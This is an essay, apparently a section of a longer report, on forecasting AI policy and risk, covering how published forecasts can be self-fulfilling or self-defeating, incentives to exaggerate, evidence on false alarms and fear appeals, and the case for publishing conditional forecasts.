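Too few AI policy forecasts seem to have been resolved so far to show whether forecasters expect too little of governments. The closest evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that were settled by mid-2025 and finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. That result does not show whether either group underestimated what governments would do.

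The evidence that forecasters have underestimated AI itself is better, and most participants in the biorisk study did so. In the 2022 tournament, experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

This makes errors about the response harder to interpret. Suppose a panel expects a strict AI law in 2030 and a dangerous system in 2035, but the system arrives in 2027 and the law comes into force in 2028. The panel was too pessimistic about how soon governments would act, but too optimistic about whether they would act in time, because the law came a year after the system. If the panel scored only the date of the law, it would conclude that it should trust governments more.

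Panels also can't measure their bias by counting how often governments act. According to Metaculus, 67% of the yes-or-no questions in one of its recent tournaments resolved as "no", close to the usual share on its site. People tend to write questions about changes that might happen, and most changes don't happen by the deadline. If two-thirds of AI bills fail, a panel that gave each a 20% chance of passing was still too pessimistic, because a third passed.

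A fair test would fix a list of proposals before anyone knows their outcomes, then compare the forecasts with the results. Suppose a panel gives each of 50 proposals a 50% chance. If the forecasts are well calibrated and the proposals are independent, between 18 and 32 will almost always succeed. If 35 succeeded, the panel probably expected too little action. Real proposals are not independent, because one election can decide whether a dozen bills pass. The list should therefore cover several countries and years.

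A panel that found a consistent error could correct for it. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, already does something similar. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts alongside versions adjusted for pessimism. An AI panel could adjust its forecasts about laws in the same way, but it would need a separate correction for its forecasts of whether those laws are adequate. For each proposal, it could ask, for instance, whether the final text will cover models that a company uses only internally, or whether the regulator will have the staff to enforce it within a year. Both answers can be checked long before anyone knows whether a catastrophe will happen.

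## How forecasts change the response they predict

Governments and companies read forecasts of AI risk, so a published forecast can change the response it was meant to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on such predictions, gives the example of telling drivers which route is predicted to be fastest. If enough of them take it, the route becomes congested and the prediction turns out wrong.

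A forecast is self-defeating if publishing it makes the predicted outcome less likely, and self-fulfilling if it makes that outcome more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton described self-fulfilling forecasts in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* in 1948. If customers hear that a sound bank is about to fail, they may all withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

Most forecasts have little effect on the outcomes they predict. A footballer doesn't stop trying to score because forecasters expect his team to win, as *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* points out. But forecasts of disaster are often meant to influence people, and some do.

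### A figure that stays accurate

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because people react to them. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani (*The Predictability of Social Events*) and Herbert Simon (in a paper on election polls) proved that, under certain conditions, there is a public forecast that stays accurate even after people react to it.

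Let P be the published risk figure and R(P) the actual risk once people have reacted to it. The forecast is accurate if R(P) = P. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that an accurate figure exists if R is bounded and continuous. Continuous means that a tiny change in the published figure never makes the actual risk jump.

For a single probability, the actual risk cannot be below a published figure of 0% or above one of 100%. Since the risk never jumps as the published figure rises between those values, the risk must equal the published figure at some point. The 1954 papers proved this with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers several linked forecasts at once.

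As an invented example, suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 40% if nobody is worried, and falls by 0.6 percentage points for every point in the published figure:

R(P) = 40% − 0.6 × P

| Published figure | Actual risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 25% | 25% |
| 40% | 16% |
| 60% | 4% |

A forecaster who ignores the reaction will publish 40%, and the actual risk will be 16%. One who expects people to solve the problem and publishes 0% will leave the risk at 40%. A published forecast P is accurate only if it equals the resulting risk, 40% − 0.6P, which happens only at 25%.

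A forecaster who could see the actual risk after each forecast could find this figure by publishing that risk as the next forecast. Publishing 40% leads to an actual risk of 16%, publishing 16% leads to about 30%, and publishing 30% leads to 22%. Each error is 0.6 times the size of the one before, so the forecasts settle at 25%. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such a forecast "performatively stable" and work out when repeated revision will reach it.

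Nobody can observe the actual risk of an AI catastrophe, so forecasters have to estimate the reaction beforehand. Palacio-Vera notes that they also need to know how much people will believe them. If people reacted half as strongly, the accurate forecast would be about 31%. If each published point lowered the risk by only 0.02 points, it would be about 39%, so a forecaster with few readers can ignore the problem.

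### When no figure is accurate

A regulator with a fixed threshold can make an accurate forecast impossible. Suppose it pauses AI development only if the published risk is 20% or more, and a pause cuts the actual risk from 40% to 10%. Any forecast of 20% or more is then too high because it triggers the pause, and any lower forecast is too low. Abaluck's tripwire avoids this problem because its forecasts are conditional on the company going ahead with its plans.

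*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that forecasters can still be right on average if they choose between figures at random. In the threshold example, they could publish 20% two-thirds of the time and just under 20% the rest of the time. The actual risk would be 10% after the first forecast and 40% after the second, which averages to 20%, as forecast. Being right on average is little help to someone making a single forecast about human extinction.

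Others have questioned how widely Simon's 1954 result applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in a well-behaved model economy, a correct public forecast may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. Some philosophers rejected Simon's proof, partly because it treats quantities such as votes as continuous. That objection matters less for forecasts of AI risk, since a probability can take any value between 0% and 100%.

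### The accurate figure is not the safest

In the example, publishing 25% is accurate, but publishing 40% would lower the actual risk by a further nine points. Publishing 67% would remove the risk, if people kept reacting in the same way. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the research, distinguishes the aim of being accurate from the aim of steering events towards a better outcome.

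Even a forecaster who cares only about a good score may have a reason to exaggerate. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, publishing 25% has an expected score of 0.188. Publishing 32% instead lowers the actual risk to about 21% and the expected score to 0.177. The 32% forecast is further from the actual risk, but it scores better because a less likely catastrophe is easier to predict. Perdomo proves that in some cases a perfectly calibrated forecast has the largest expected error of any forecast. The same incentive could be dangerous if high figures made a catastrophe more likely, because forecasters could then improve their scores by helping to make it almost certain.

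### Reasons to exaggerate

The argument for exaggerating a forecast is that the stakes are high and that a prediction may move people more than a warning does. Schubert suggests that a warning may move them less because they assume somebody will act on it. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that climate scientists are tempted to exaggerate. They tend to be more alarming in the media than in their papers, and they worry that a forecast that allowed for future climate policy would weaken support for it.

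Forecasters may also be under pressure to sound less worried than they are. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 people, including AI researchers, legal experts and local policymakers. People were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large dangers because they expected to be blamed for being alarmist and wasting money if nothing happened. They were more reluctant when they would be alone in warning or when the danger was speculative. If published risk estimates are too low for this reason, exaggeration might partly correct them, but nobody knows by how much. Caviola and colleagues propose letting experts give warnings anonymously, which would reduce the pressure without adding a new error.

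Exaggeration also stops working once people notice it. Suppose forecasters who believe 25% regularly publish 40%, and readers learn to divide every figure by 1.6. A forecaster who wants the effect of 40% now has to publish 64%. Readers treat an honest forecast of 25% as about 16%, so in the example the actual risk rises to about 31%.

Exaggeration can also lead a government to tackle the wrong danger. Suppose it can afford only one programme, which could halve either a 10% risk from AI or a 15% risk from pandemics. It should spend the money on pandemics, which would remove 7.5 percentage points of risk. If AI forecasters publish 20% to be persuasive, the government will spend it on AI and remove only 5 points. The pandemic forecasters then have a reason to exaggerate too.

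### What false alarms do to trust

Much of the evidence on false alarms comes from tornado warnings. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so researchers can compare places where false alarms are more common with places where they are less common.

Simmons and Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), studied tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of an area's warnings that were false alarms raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%. The harm from more false alarms roughly cancelled the benefit of earlier warnings, so forecasters could not save lives by issuing warnings more readily.

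In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of each tornado event what they had done, but did not observe whether they took shelter. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to say they had protected themselves. Yet respondents did not seem to know how common false alarms were. About 65% rated them 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, though in most areas more than half of all warnings were false. The researchers urge caution about their result, and much earlier research had found no such effect.

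Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect either. In four surveys of about 4,160 people in the southeastern United States, a county's actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take it.

These studies suggest that honest false alarms may do some harm, but they don't show that people soon stop listening. They are weaker evidence about exaggeration, because the weather forecasters believed their warnings. Many people in the survey by Trainor and colleagues distinguished justified false alarms from unjustified ones without being asked, though how they defined a false alarm did not predict what they did in a storm. A forecaster caught inflating a figure would find that harder to explain than a reasonable mistake.

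Giving a probability may help people act on a forecast. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had people decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with a large penalty for not salting when the roads froze. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Adding a probability to the forecast made people more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions. A briefing by the UCL Warning Research Centre, *False alarms and near misses* (2023), similarly advises agencies to be transparent to protect trust.

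If AI forecasters publish a 25% chance of catastrophe and none follows, some people will call the forecast a false alarm. Critics said the same about many of the real dangers that Hansen and Tickner reviewed.

### When fear prompts action

Frightening messages usually have some effect. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 articles with more than 27,000 participants. On average, such messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations towards the recommended position, so a typical person who saw one ended up closer to that position than about 61% of those who did not. The researchers found no circumstances in which the messages backfired.

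However, high fear worked no better than moderate fear in the 21 groups that allowed a comparison. If the same is true of AI, raising a published risk estimate from 25% to 40% may do little to strengthen the response, since 25% is already frightening enough.

People's response to a warning depends more on whether they think acting will help than on whether they think they can act. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) analysed 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants. Frightening messages had a stronger effect when people were told that the recommended action worked, but telling them that they were capable of taking it made no clear difference.

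A popular theory in health communication predicts that people who feel threatened but see no effective remedy will try to control their fear instead of the danger, for instance by avoiding the subject or rejecting the message (*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, 2026). *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found that fear can produce such avoidance as well as useful action. This is the main reason to worry about resignation, because a forecast that catastrophe is nearly certain whatever anyone does presents a severe threat and no remedy.

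These findings may not carry over well to AI. Most of the studies concern dangers to a person's own health, which people can reduce on their own by getting a vaccine or wearing a seat belt, whereas only governments and companies can do much about AI risk. The studies also measure intentions more often than actions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles, and the only one that measured behaviour found that a frightening message made no difference to how many people were vaccinated. In the experiment reported in *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* (2022), a more threatening article did not increase people's intention to follow the rules, but it also made them feel only slightly more threatened.

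The evidence therefore gives forecasters little reason to inflate their risk estimates and good reason to say what would reduce the risk. A legislator who hears that strict testing would cut a 40% risk to 5% has a better reason to vote for strict testing than one who hears only that the risk is 60%.

### Rudner and Jeffrey on values in science

Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether the consequences of a mistake should influence a scientist's conclusions. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that they must. Evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles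 has no defects.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. A scientist cannot know every decision that will depend on a hypothesis, and a mistake may be trivial for one decision and fatal for another, so no single standard of evidence suits them all.

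Rudner had anticipated this answer. He thought that a scientist who reports a probability of 25% still accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 25%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. A defender of Jeffrey can say that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. Rudner still has a point, because an AI forecaster has to decide which dangers to study, how long to look for errors and whether to publish a rough estimate, and it is reasonable to take more care when lives depend on the result.

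None of this justifies a forecaster publishing 40% when they believe the probability is 25%. Rudner's argument is about how much evidence a scientist needs before reaching a conclusion, not about reporting a different one. Jeffrey's advice is better for the published figure, because readers can add their own margin of safety to an honest probability.

### Expecting others to fail

Pessimism about other people can be self-fulfilling. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Customers in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits.

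Suppose each of ten AI companies would slow down if it expected at least six of the others to do so. A forecast that all ten will slow down would come true if they all believed it, and so would a forecast that none will. A forecaster therefore cannot choose between the two on accuracy alone. Palacio-Vera finds that in a group of trackers, the main obstacle to a correct public forecast is that people may not believe it.

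A forecast that society will under-respond to AI risk may discourage people who are more willing to act when they expect others to. Ngo worries that scenarios that treat a race as inevitable can make cooperation look naive. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" also seem to depend on what others do, because they say that no company or country can easily slow down alone. But some people may do more when they expect others to do less. A legislator might work harder on AI safety after hearing that nobody else in parliament will.

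A forecast that AI is very dangerous and that everyone will race to build it could push people in opposite directions. The danger gives them a reason to act, but expecting a race makes acting alone seem pointless. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger for AI.

Falsely optimistic forecasts would not solve this. If a company slowed down because a forecaster wrongly predicted that its rivals would follow, it might lose customers, and it would be less likely to trust the next forecast. It would be better to find out and publish how many companies would slow down if the others did. If eight of the ten said yes, each would learn that it had more potential partners than it thought, without anyone pretending that an agreement was likely.

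### Publishing the conditional forecasts too

Forecasters can avoid much of the conflict between honesty and influence by publishing conditional forecasts next to their best estimate. In the first example, a forecaster could write, "The risk is 40% if nobody responds. We expect some response, partly because of this forecast, so our best estimate is 25%." Readers see both the alarming figure and the best estimate, and neither misleads them. If the forecaster adds that strict testing would reduce the risk to 5%, readers also learn that acting would help.

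People's reactions are much less likely to make a conditional forecast wrong, because they change whether the condition holds, not what would happen if it did. However, when a report gives both a best estimate and a higher conditional figure, many readers will remember only one of them, as happened with the CDC's Ebola projection. Putting the best estimate first, and the condition in the same sentence as the higher figure, would make this less likely, though a journalist can still quote the figure without the condition.

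The best estimate still depends on how people will react to it, so a forecaster who is unsure of the reaction can give a range. If publishing each percentage point of forecast risk might lower the actual risk by 0.3 to 0.9 points, the accurate figure in the example lies between 21% and 31%.

Conditional forecasts are least helpful when expectations are self-fulfilling. For instance, publishing a 5% chance of an international agreement may discourage the people who would have to negotiate it. The forecaster can explain what would make an agreement more likely, but cannot remove the discouraging effect without withholding the estimate.
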